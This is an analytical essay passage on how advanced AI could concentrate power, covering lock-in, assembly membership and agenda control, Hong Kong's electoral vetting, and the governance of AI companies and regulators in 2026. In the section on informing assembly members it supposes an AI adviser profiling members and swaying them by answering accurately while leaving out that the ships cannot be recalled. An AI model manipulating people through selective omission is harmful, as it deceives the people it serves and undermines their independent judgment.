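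80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* acknowledges that there have been almost no coups in mature democracies. But that record comes entirely from a world in which plotters needed the help of many other people.

### Workers and taxpayers

A similar outcome could also come about in ways that look better for the public. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined a United States that still holds elections, but where small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Almost nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering better handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in. No one has seized power in this scenario, and the public might find it hard to say when it lost control.

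Hadshar first argues that a government can imprison workers but can't confiscate their ability to work and give it to somebody else. Large projects have therefore required many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours puts Amazon's workforce at 1.5 million.

In the space-settlement example, 60 percent of humanity wanted to wait a century. That majority could stop the ships if enough engineers, builders and guards agreed with it and refused to work. If machines build and guard the ships, a strike has no effect and the consortium can ignore the vote with few consequences.

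Money would also become more powerful. Today, a billionaire who wants a million workers has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to do the job and organise them. Raising more people takes decades. With AI, the billionaire could buy computing power and run more copies of the AI. Hadshar expects this to strengthen the loop in which wealth brings influence and influence brings more wealth.

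Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well on dividends or state payments but have a shrinking influence over what the economy does. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford food and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and electricity. Relative disempowerment is enough for the problem considered here, because a faction could capture a deliberating body without letting anyone go hungry.

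Drago and Laine argue that states invest in schools and hospitals partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. AI could remove this motive, a loss they call the "intelligence curse". A common reply is that parents will always want human teachers, but they answer that this doesn't mean anyone will be willing to fund the schools. They also suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average wealthy OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from taxes on AI companies approached the oil figures, they would see it as a sign that the curse was setting in.

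People might replace their lost bargaining power with something else, such as shares in AI companies or a guaranteed income. These would help, but a government can tax shares away or stop the payments. Votes may be more durable. Drago and Laine cite research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies escaped this harm. This is probably the best evidence against Drago and Laine's own pessimism, although even Norway's government still needed its people for almost everything except the oil.

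*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while the society around it erodes. The objection has some merit, because chip factories and power grids depend on functioning economies, and a severe political crisis might slow AI down while workers still had some leverage. It is weaker against Hadshar's version, in which the economy booms throughout.

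### Whether any faction could get far enough ahead

A small group would find it hardest to dominate if many others had equally good AI. Whether others will have it depends partly on how quickly AI improves. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times faster. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade once AI can replace human researchers.

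Rapid growth in AI capability makes a small head start more valuable. If capability doubles every year, a company six months ahead has an advantage of about 40 percent. If it doubles every month, the same company's AI is 64 times as capable as its rival's. These rates are illustrative, and many people doubt that growth will be so fast or stay fast for long, because experiments take time and computing power is limited. 80,000 Hours accepts that growth might stall and let slower companies catch up, or that commercial competition might keep giving consumers better models. Hadshar expects substantial gaps even without a dramatic acceleration.

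Wide access to models would also spread power less than it first appears, because someone with a million times more computing power than another user of the same model could run a whole workforce of AIs while the other user has only an assistant.

Competition between AI developers protects against some factions better than others. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher with a single leading AI project, but still serious with several. Competition restrains a company's leaders most, because they would need an advantage over their rivals. A head of state who already commands the army can buy AI from all of the competing companies and needs only soldiers who won't refuse orders. Rival countries might prevent that ruler from taking over the world, but if rulers elsewhere also seized power at home, each could send a hand-picked delegation to a world assembly.

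For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks over the following five years. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

The experts gave "power centralization" an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the highest score of 3.49. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 18 percent if governments and companies carried on as usual, and at 11 percent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. When asked for their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent of the experts named power centralization. Only "weapons and cyberattacks" was named more often, at 26.8 percent.

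These figures are not estimates of the chance that a faction will capture humanity's future. The category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic. The experts rated the severity of risks only in their own areas of expertise, where they may worry more than other people would, and there is no historical record to check their ratings against. Still, the study shows that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond the small group of researchers who write about AI-enabled coups.

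### Lock-in escape velocity

A faction that gained control would still have to keep it. MacAskill argues in Forethought's essay on path-dependence that rulers would not need a plan for the next thousand years, which no ruler today could credibly make. If the leaders of a world government could very probably stay in power for 10 years, they could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

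A regime with a 10 percent chance of falling in every decade has practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years. If it instead faces a 10 percent risk in each stage, and the first stage lasts a decade and each later one is twice as long as the one before, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years. That regime would still fall eventually. But if the risk also halves at each stage, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the chance of lasting forever is about 81 percent. Lasting forever therefore requires the risk per stage to keep falling fast enough, and the question is whether advanced AI could make that happen.

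Bueno de Mesquita said in the Growth Lab talk that the longer leaders stay in office, the less likely they are to lose power by any means except dying. Supporters can't expect future rewards from a dying ruler, and he observed that this often leads to liberalisation. Medicine that greatly extended life would remove this weakness. It would also give rulers a selfish reason to plan further ahead, since they would live to enjoy the results. MacAskill imagines Stalin surviving as a digital copy and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with further copies of himself.

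Heirs have been another source of change, since children rarely share all of their parents' values. A regime that could design the minds of its successors, or of the whole population, could prevent that disagreement. It might not need a secret police, because its citizens would sincerely approve of it. An AI system built to enforce the founders' rules would guard against anyone who still disagreed.

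Regimes have also fallen to foreign rivals and unexpected technologies. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would face few surprises. Robin Hanson's observation that even long-lived institutions drift is still a reason for doubt, since no one has tested these methods and the first ten years might go badly wrong. But MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before the methods exist, because leaders need only enough control to be the ones who develop them.

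Better institutions can entrench themselves by the same process. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have started such a process when they wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, with amendments, for more than two centuries. A free deliberating body could use its first secure years to make itself harder to capture.

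## How control of membership, agenda and information decides a deliberation

A faction that no longer needs most people's help may still want their approval, because an assembly's verdict is harder to challenge than a decree. Somebody has to call the assembly, decide who belongs to it, write the question, brief the members, count the votes, carry out the result and decide what happens if the members can't agree. A faction can get the verdict it wants by controlling just one or two of these steps.

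### Who calls the assembly

The closest historical parallels are constituent assemblies, which write constitutions meant to bind people for generations. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1995) distinguishes two kinds of limit on these assemblies. Outsiders impose *upstream constraints*, such as instructions from the convener, before an assembly starts to deliberate. *Downstream constraints* come from the need for someone else to ratify the result. Both often have the same source, since the convener usually decides who must ratify.

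Conveners often fail to get what they asked for. In 1787, the Continental Congress told the Federal Convention in Philadelphia to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, the existing agreement among the American states. The delegates wrote a new constitution instead. They also sent it to special state conventions rather than the state legislatures, and decided that approval by nine states was enough, although their instructions required all of them.

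West Germany's framers did something similar in 1949. The occupying powers wanted a weak central government and ratification by referendum. The framers argued that a referendum would give Communist propaganda an opening and that a very decentralised country would be vulnerable. They avoided the referendum and some of the decentralisation. Elster sums up such cases with the slogan "Let the kingmaker beware of the king." People usually call a constituent assembly because the old regime has failed, so its members see little reason to obey that regime. Elster (2015) adds that conveners may try to impose their preferences, but that the assembly decides everything once it meets.

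This is encouraging, but all of these conveners were in a weak position. The Continental Congress could barely govern, and the occupying powers disagreed among themselves. A faction whose AI systems ran a booming economy and a loyal army would be in a strong position when it called an assembly.

A strong convener can also choose not to use its advantage. After Communist rule collapsed in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel and his advisers wrote the electoral law for the new constituent assembly. A majority system would have let their movement win the elections overwhelmingly, and Havel liked such systems because people could vote for individuals. He and his advisers chose proportional representation anyway, so that every political tendency, including the Communists, would have seats.

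### Who counts as the people

People who want to vote on who should belong to the deliberating body must first decide who can take part in that vote. Deciding that democratically would require an earlier vote, and so on without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983. As Song (2012) explains in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Whelan thought democracy could not solve it, because a group has to exist before it can make decisions democratically.

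The problem arises in ordinary politics too. Gustaf Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* gives the example of Northern Ireland. An old-style unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be sincere democrats, but the unionist would want a referendum in Northern Ireland or the whole United Kingdom, while the nationalist would consider those borders arbitrary.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter would let every people define itself. Robert Dahl, a political scientist, objected that Britain would then arguably have been a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. Schumpeter's rule would suit a faction, since whoever was already in charge could decide who belonged to the people.

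Many theorists now prefer the *all-affected principle*, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Arrhenius (2004) defends it in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* with an imaginary US referendum on where to test nuclear weapons. Americans vote to test them near the Mexican border, where the wind will carry the fallout only to Mexicans. There is nothing undemocratic about this decision if existing borders settle who may vote.

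Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision would extend the vote to people far outside a state's territory, and potentially to nearly everyone in the world. Whelan and Dahl had complained that it would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies that it is an ideal for judging institutions, and that no one has to apply it directly to each vote. Some cases are still awkward for the principle. For example, a rejected suitor is deeply affected by somebody else's choice of spouse, but nobody thinks the suitor should get a vote.

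Others would include everyone subject to a government's laws or coercion. Arash Abizadeh extends this to foreigners whom the state coerces from outside its territory. Song objects that such large and shifting electorates would undermine political equality, which depends on stable institutions and enough solidarity for people to listen to one another. She would keep the boundaries of the state and rejects a single world electorate.

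Laura Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that any general principle answers that question. She regards democracy as a set of institutions justified by other values, such as equality, peace and security, so the right decision-makers depend on the circumstances. Ben Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, suggests limiting what a group may do instead of changing who belongs to it. For space settlement, this could mean that no group may claim a star system for itself, however fairly its members voted.

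These disagreements matter less when a decision would permanently bind the whole world. Everyone alive would be affected by it and subject to it, so two of the leading answers support the same electorate, and the complaint about shifting electorates is much weaker. Song's concern about solidarity remains, and so does the question of who would represent people not yet born.

In practice, a faction can pick whichever membership principle admits the voters it wants. The consortium that gave seats only to countries that had signed its space treaty could argue that the treaty bound nobody else. If AI systems or digital copies of people ever qualified for membership, whoever owned the computers could make more voters.

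An unfair starting electorate may also be hard to correct. The chapter *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), points out that people who have the vote resist sharing it, because each new voter dilutes their own power. Middle-class Britons who won the vote in 1832 were not eager to extend it to the workers who had hoped for their help.

### Vetting the candidates in Hong Kong

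A faction can decide who may run for office without changing who may vote. In March 2021, after mass protests and filibusters by opposition lawmakers in Hong Kong, China's National People's Congress voted 2,895 to 0, with one abstention, to redesign the territory's elections, according to NPC Observer's *NPC’s Hong Kong Electoral Overhaul Decision Explained* (2021). Its Standing Committee filled in the details that month.

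| How members reach the Legislative Council | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote in geographical districts | 35 | 20 |
| Professional and special-interest constituencies | 35 | 30 |
| Election Committee | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 90 |

The site's follow-up, *NPC Standing Committee Approves Overhaul of Hong Kong’s Electoral System* (2021), describes the new system, in which the Election Committee has 1,500 seats in five sectors. Every candidate for the legislature needs nominations from at least two members of each sector, so any one sector can keep a candidate off the ballot, including the sector made up of Hong Kong's delegates to national bodies and representatives of national organisations.

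The national security police then review each candidate, and a committee chaired by the Chief Executive, who heads Hong Kong's government, advises on whether the candidate is loyal. A review committee makes the final decision, which no court can overturn. According to Hong Kong's Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau, the Chief Executive appoints all the members of that review committee. The Chief Executive therefore appoints the people who decide who may stand for the Election Committee, and the Election Committee elects the Chief Executive, whom Beijing then formally appoints.

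Even without vetting, the opposition could now expect at most half of the popularly elected seats, down from about 60 percent, because each new district has two seats, voters choose one candidate, and the top two win. Changing the rules back would be even harder. Such changes used to need a two-thirds vote in Hong Kong's own legislature, but now only the Standing Committee in Beijing can propose and approve them.

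Hong Kong's Legislative Council election of December 2025 had 1,466 electors for the Election Committee's 40 seats, or about 37 per seat, according to the government's *Legislative Council General Election provisional voter turnout* (2025). About 4.13 million registered voters shared the 20 seats filled by popular vote, or over 200,000 per seat, according to TVB News' *Legco election's turnout rate exceeds 31 percent* (2025). Pro-establishment candidates won all 90 seats (Firstpost, 2025), and they could have done so without anyone falsifying a ballot.

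Turnout is a poor guide to what the public thought. It rose from 30.2 percent in 2021 to 31.9 percent in 2025, but the South China Morning Post's *Legislative Council election 2025* (2025) noted that 33,000 fewer people voted. The percentage rose because the register had shrunk by about 340,000. The election also came just over a week after a deadly fire, which may have affected who voted.

An official of the Standing Committee argued that Hong Kong could reach its promised goal of universal suffrage "earlier" if only "patriots" held office. That may be true, because a ruler who has approved all the candidates risks little by letting everybody vote.

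Hong Kong's police only had to investigate people who wanted to stand for election. A faction with advanced AI and enough personal data could assess every adult and predict how each would vote on a deferred question. It could then quietly remove its likely opponents from the pool, even when a lottery picks the members.

### Who writes the question

An assembly with fair membership can still reach different results depending on the order in which it considers its options. Suppose that three equal groups are choosing between settling other star systems now, settling only the nearest ones, and waiting a century. They rank the options as follows:

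| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Settle now | Nearest only | Wait |
| Group B | Nearest only | Wait | Settle now |
| Group C | Wait | Settle now | Nearest only |

Two-thirds of the members prefer settling now to settling only the nearest systems, two-thirds prefer settling only the nearest systems to waiting, and two-thirds prefer waiting to settling now. If the chair first puts "nearest only" against "wait", "nearest only" wins and then loses to "settle now". A chair who wants to wait can get that result by starting with "settle now" against "nearest only". Any of the three options can win if the chair puts it last.

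Elster reports that the political scientist William Riker found such a cycle at the Federal Convention, where delegates were considering three ways to elect the president. Members who see the trap can escape it by voting tactically, but they need to know how everyone else ranks the options. A faction that used AI to model each member could work out these rankings before the assembly met, when the members still knew little about one another.

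### Who informs the members

People asked to judge a technical question depend on experts. In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to consider whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one species into another. The mayor feared a plague, and leading scientists publicly disagreed about the danger. The city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members included a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor.

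An opinion piece in The Observer (2026) recommends the board as a model for decisions about AI. It says the members held hearings for months and questioned both sides. They allowed the research to go ahead under safeguards much like those scientists had recommended after their own conference at Asilomar, California, the year before. Biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge. The article credits the city's clear rules, but the presence of Harvard and MIT probably mattered a lot too.

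The board largely agreed with the scientists, but Harvard, which wanted the laboratory, had not chosen the board's members. The residents could hear from scientists who opposed the project and could have recommended against it. If Harvard had picked the members and the witnesses, the same verdict would have been much weaker evidence that the research was safe. AI companies have run their own public consultations, and they too have an interest in the answer.

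Elster recommends keeping the role of experts in constitution-making to a minimum, mostly because political settlements tend to last longer than technical ones. That advice would be hard to follow for a choice about star systems or redesigned bodies, because the members would need a great deal of help, much of it from AI.

In the assembly of 1,000 where 600 members want to wait a century, the consortium has to change the minds of 101 opponents, about one in six, to win a majority. An AI adviser that had talked with each member for months could probably identify the most persuadable ones and find the arguments that would move them. It might do this without lying, by answering every question accurately but not mentioning that nobody can recall the ships.

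Human experts have biases too, but twenty experts with different employers are unlikely to lean the same way on everything. If all the members consult copies of one AI system, any bias in it reaches the whole assembly at once, and the members may take their growing agreement as a sign that they are getting closer to the truth. They could check its advice against a rival developer's system, if the convener let them and the same faction hadn't influenced both systems.

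People can sometimes judge a proposal without understanding it. Lupia (1992) modelled referendums in which voters know little about the proposed change and aren't sure what the proposer wants, but can learn from credible endorsements. A voter with no time to study a mining bill might notice that the mining companies support it and the local doctors oppose it. This shortcut is useful only if the endorsers are independent, so a faction that selects the experts can make it useless without hiding any documents.

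Secrecy can also help or harm a deliberation. The delegates in Philadelphia met behind closed doors because they thought that people who had taken a position in public would be too vain to change their minds. Elster agrees that secrecy makes discussion more honest but warns that it also encourages bargaining between interests. If a faction's AI monitored a closed meeting, the public could not hear the arguments, and members would still have to worry about saying the wrong thing in front of someone powerful.

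### Counting votes at the Estates-General

In 1789, Louis XVI of France was nearly bankrupt and called the Estates-General, an assembly representing the clergy, the nobility and the commoners, to raise money. The king had given the commoners, known as the Third Estate, as many delegates as the other two estates combined, but the extra delegates would matter only if votes were counted by delegate rather than by estate.

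The same delegates with the same opinions can produce opposite results under different voting rules. Suppose, in round numbers, that the Third Estate has 600 delegates and the clergy and nobility have 300 each. If each estate casts one vote, the clergy and nobility can win every dispute by two to one. A bare majority inside each of those two estates is enough, so 302 delegates can defeat the other 898. If each delegate has a vote, the Third Estate ties the other two 600 to 600 and needs only one defector from them to win.

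Many delegates had arrived with instructions from their constituents to keep voting by estate and to give the king an absolute veto under the new constitution. The assembly ignored both instructions. One delegate, the Abbé Sieyès, argued that people bound by instructions could not deliberate, because the purpose of meeting was to listen to others and change one's mind. The Third Estate won the dispute over voting, and the assembly, which the king had called to fix his finances, turned to rewriting the constitution.

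Early in July, the king reinforced the troops around Versailles, where the assembly was sitting. The Comte de Mirabeau warned him that the soldiers might forget their contracts and remember that "by nature they are men." When the delegates asked the king to withdraw the troops, he offered to move the assembly to Noyon or Soissons, well away from Paris. They couldn't accept, because the Paris crowds were their protection. The delegates decided to send him another delegation, the Bastille fell the next day, and the king then agreed to send the troops away.

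The crowds that protected the delegates also put pressure on them. Radicals insisted on roll-call votes, and lists of those who had opposed radical measures circulated in Paris. Elster thinks the resulting fear did much to defeat both the absolute veto and a second chamber. The assembly had escaped its convener's control, but some members now voted against their own convictions to please the crowds. Elster recommends that constituent assemblies meet far from big cities and that armed forces keep away.

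The Third Estate escaped voting by estate in 1789 only because the king doubted that his army would obey him. If he had had automated forces that reliably obeyed him, he could have kept them at Versailles and insisted on voting by estate.

### What happens if the members do not agree

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed votes in which one party, which they call the agenda setter, makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If voters reject it, they get the default outcome. The worse that outcome is for the voters, the more power the setter has.

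Suppose an assembly has to decide what percentage of a new star system's resources settlers must share with the rest of humanity. Each member prefers the option closest to their own ideal. The middle member wants 50%, half of the others want less, and half want more. Only the consortium can make a proposal, and it wants 10%. If the vote fails, an old treaty sets the figure at 80%.

For the middle member, 80 is 30 points too high. A proposal of 20 would be 30 points too low, which is equally bad, so the middle member will accept a proposal just above 20. Everyone who wants less than 50 will accept it too, so the consortium proposes 21 and wins.

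If the treaty had set the figure at 95, the default would be 45 points from the middle member's ideal. That member would then prefer any figure between 5 and 95 to the default, so the consortium could get exactly the 10 it wants without coercing members, miscounting votes or changing anyone's opinion.

| Default outcome | What the consortium can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 80 | Just above 20 |
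| 95 | 10 |

An extreme default on either side helps the consortium. With a default of 0, the ships would leave with no sharing, and the middle member would rather have 10 than nothing. A default of 50 gives the consortium no leverage.

Romer and Rosenthal were concerned with smaller cases, such as a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget. They suggested testing their model in Oregon, where a school district could spend a certain amount without voter approval. This amount, which was the fallback if voters rejected a proposed budget, depended on the district's 1916 tax base and was zero in many districts. Other things being equal, a district with a low fallback should end up spending more, because voters will accept a larger budget to avoid it. The same reasoning led them to warn that "zero-base budgeting", a reform meant to make agencies justify all their spending from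 scratch, might give those agencies more power.

In the model, the law normally fixes the default, so the setter does not control it. But a faction with its own launch sites and AI workforce could fix the default itself, because the default would be whatever its machines did when talks failed. Whoever controls the default and writes the proposal can win a free vote. If members could amend the proposal, somebody would suggest 50, which beats any other figure in this example.

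Taking away control of the default isn't always enough either. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who can keep making proposals, where each one that passes becomes the new default. Suppose three members hold 30 units of land each and the setter holds 10. The setter proposes to take the third member's land and give one unit to each of the other two, and wins by two votes to one. The members now hold 31, 31 and 0. The next two proposals leave them with 32, 0 and 1, and then 0, 1 and 2. Each passes by two votes to one, and the setter ends up with 97 of the 100 units.

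The members in this example fail to look ahead, but Ali and colleagues prove that the setter can get its favourite outcome even when voters foresee the later proposals, whatever the first default was. Their proof requires a condition on preferences that holds when there are many ways to divide things up. Most of the deferred questions allow many divisions, since they involve dividing enormous resources among many groups.

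### Who carries out the result

Suppose the assembly now writes its own proposal, but the consortium has to approve it because its ships will carry it out. Without an agreement, the ships leave and the settlers share nothing. The consortium wants 10 and would be equally unhappy with 0 or 20, so it will reject anything above 20. Most members want far more than that, but they would be wise to ask for 19. This is a downstream constraint, and it can shape the text without anybody using a veto. Louis XVI claimed such a veto over the constitution of 1791, and the delegates knew he would use it unless the constitution gave him a veto over later laws.

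A faction can also disguise a threat as a warning. During Poland's Round Table Talks in 1989, the Communist government warned the opposition that taking reform too far might lead to a Soviet intervention, which neither side wanted. It never threatened the opposition with Soviet troops. An AI company might similarly tell an assembly that waiting would let a less careful rival go first. The warning could be true, but the company might hold most of the evidence about what its rivals could do.

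Elster advises setting a time limit so that no group can get its way by delaying. But the default takes effect when time runs out, so a faction that likes the default only has to keep everyone talking until then. Grounding all ships until the members agree would shift this advantage from the consortium to anyone who never wants to launch, which was part of Robin Hanson's worry about a reflection that no one can end. Somebody would also need the power to keep the ships on the ground.

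## Who holds these powers in late 2026

In December 2026, a small number of people already decide how the most advanced AI systems behave, who can buy the chips those systems run on, and whether to consult anyone else. Most of them work for a handful of American companies or for the American and Chinese governments. But no company or government could make the whole world accept its choice of who deliberates about the long-run future.

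### Anthropic

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The new shareholders got a claim on its profits but almost no control over the company.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that a single special share in Anthropic carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders holds that share, and Anthropic can't dilute its voting power by issuing more stock.

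Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to vote the special share, so any four of them can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. In most shareholder votes at the company, one of the world's most valuable, those four could outvote the other three founders and all outside investors combined, which makes them a winning coalition in the terms of selectorate theory.

The founders own only about 10 percent of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's ordinary shares at another 1.6 percent of the vote, so the seven founders have about 61 percent when they all agree. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but a founder could give away 98 percent without losing any say over the special share.

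The founders' control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, control could become even more concentrated, because if only three founders remained, two would be a majority. If the founders can't reach a majority, their share of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the public's votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, however, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. In October, the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth trustee seat was empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum writer loops (2026), the trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust isn't public.

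NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to rely on its directors to do so, or replace them with people who would. A vacant seat can also weaken the trust. Before the listing, one of its four board seats was vacant, which left its directors with three of the six votes. loops reports that the chief executive could break a tie.

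Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' special share lapses, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace them all at once. This could keep the company's AI away from a would-be dictator, but it would protect bad directors just as well as good ones.

Amazon and Google have influence over Anthropic even though their special class of shares generally carries no vote. At the offer price, each held a stake worth over $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Both are also among Anthropic's suppliers, and Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It can't easily ignore the wishes of companies whose data centres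 it needs.

### OpenAI

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Under the structure that the company adopted in October 2025, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation then owned 26 percent of the business, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. A special share lets the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sells its stake, as the campaigner Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

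The Foundation can also stop the release of a model, according to the *November update* from the campaign group Not For Private Gain. Formally, this gives it more power than Anthropic's trust. But the Foundation's board had eight members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and seven of them also sat on the board of the business the Foundation is supposed to supervise. OpenAI planned to have one of the seven leave the business's board within a year while staying on the Foundation's, which would leave six people on both.

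The same eight people oversee the Foundation's interests in OpenAI, which were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The Foundation made grants of about $41 million that year, but this is little evidence of its plans because it had held the new shares for only two months by the end of the year. If OpenAI grows as its leaders hope, the Foundation's board will have a large say in how people outside the company share in the gains.

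OpenAI's history also shows that the right to appoint and dismiss people can give less power than it appears to. On November 17, 2023, its board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but couldn't run the company without its staff and its investors' money.

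When OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it planned to go public, Altman argued that a handful of companies or governments shouldn't control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). He wants the technology distributed broadly, which would let many more people use AI but wouldn't give them a vote on the rules it follows.

### Who writes the rules for the models

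Each company sets those rules in a *model constitution*, a document stating the values and rules its AI models should follow. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. In the February 2026 interview on AI character with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that a handful of companies were deciding how much discretion AI systems have and how they use it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested it was really a handful of people inside those companies, and MacAskill agreed. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI had teams working on their models' character, while Google DeepMind, as far as he knew, did not.

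Anthropic has named the philosopher Amanda Askell as the primary author of the constitution it published in January 2026. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, wrote significant parts, and Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan also contributed. Olah and Kaplan are among the seven founders who control the special share. OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec. Both companies have asked members of the public for their views, but the companies decide what to do with the answers.

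MacAskill compares choosing an AI's character to choosing the personality of the world's entire workforce, because he expects AI eventually to do nearly all the work. The rules for that character would matter most in rare emergencies, such as a constitutional crisis or an attempt to seize power. Forethought describes a scenario in which a robot army's duties to the law and to the head of state conflict. The people who write the AI's constitution could decide which duty comes first.

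They could avoid that responsibility by making AI completely obedient. MacAskill compares such an AI to a hammer, which its user can use to hit anything. An obedient AI might be safer in one respect, since it would have no goals of its own to pursue against people's wishes, but whoever controlled it would have the final say.

At the other extreme, an AI could push its makers' moral views. Wiblin suggested that many people would find it creepy for an AI to weigh their requests against its own idea of how to improve them, especially if they disagreed with its makers' philosophy. MacAskill answered that AI should have only broad, uncontroversial aims, such as helping people reflect and keeping power widely spread. Leaving more to users reduces the writers' power but gives more to users who command armies or own data centres. Either way, someone at the company has to decide how much to leave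 to users.

### Washington and Beijing

By December 4, 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

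| Proposal | Notable feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The government must approve an advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The president appoints and can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, so each proposal would probably give the White House more influence over AI companies. That influence could restrain a reckless company, but it could also help a president who wanted to favour a loyal developer. The proposals deal with whether a model is dangerous, which is a much narrower question than who should settle humanity's largest choices.

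The US government already has considerable power over Chinese developers through the supply of chips. Many Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to such data centres entirely.

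China proposed export controls of its own on October 16. According to AsiaOne, the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it through a website or an app. They would exempt technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

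Beijing also directly influences what Chinese models tell the public. Since August 2023, China's rules for generative AI have required providers to uphold "core socialist values", so the state in effect sets some of the values their models must follow. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must also undergo a security assessment. Outsiders know much less about how far officials direct the developers' research, or who would prevail if a company and the Communist Party disagreed about how to use a very powerful system.

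### Which humans?

Leaders of rival countries agree that people should stay in charge of AI. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and beneficial use. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in Shenzhen earlier that month, and China's account of the meeting said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

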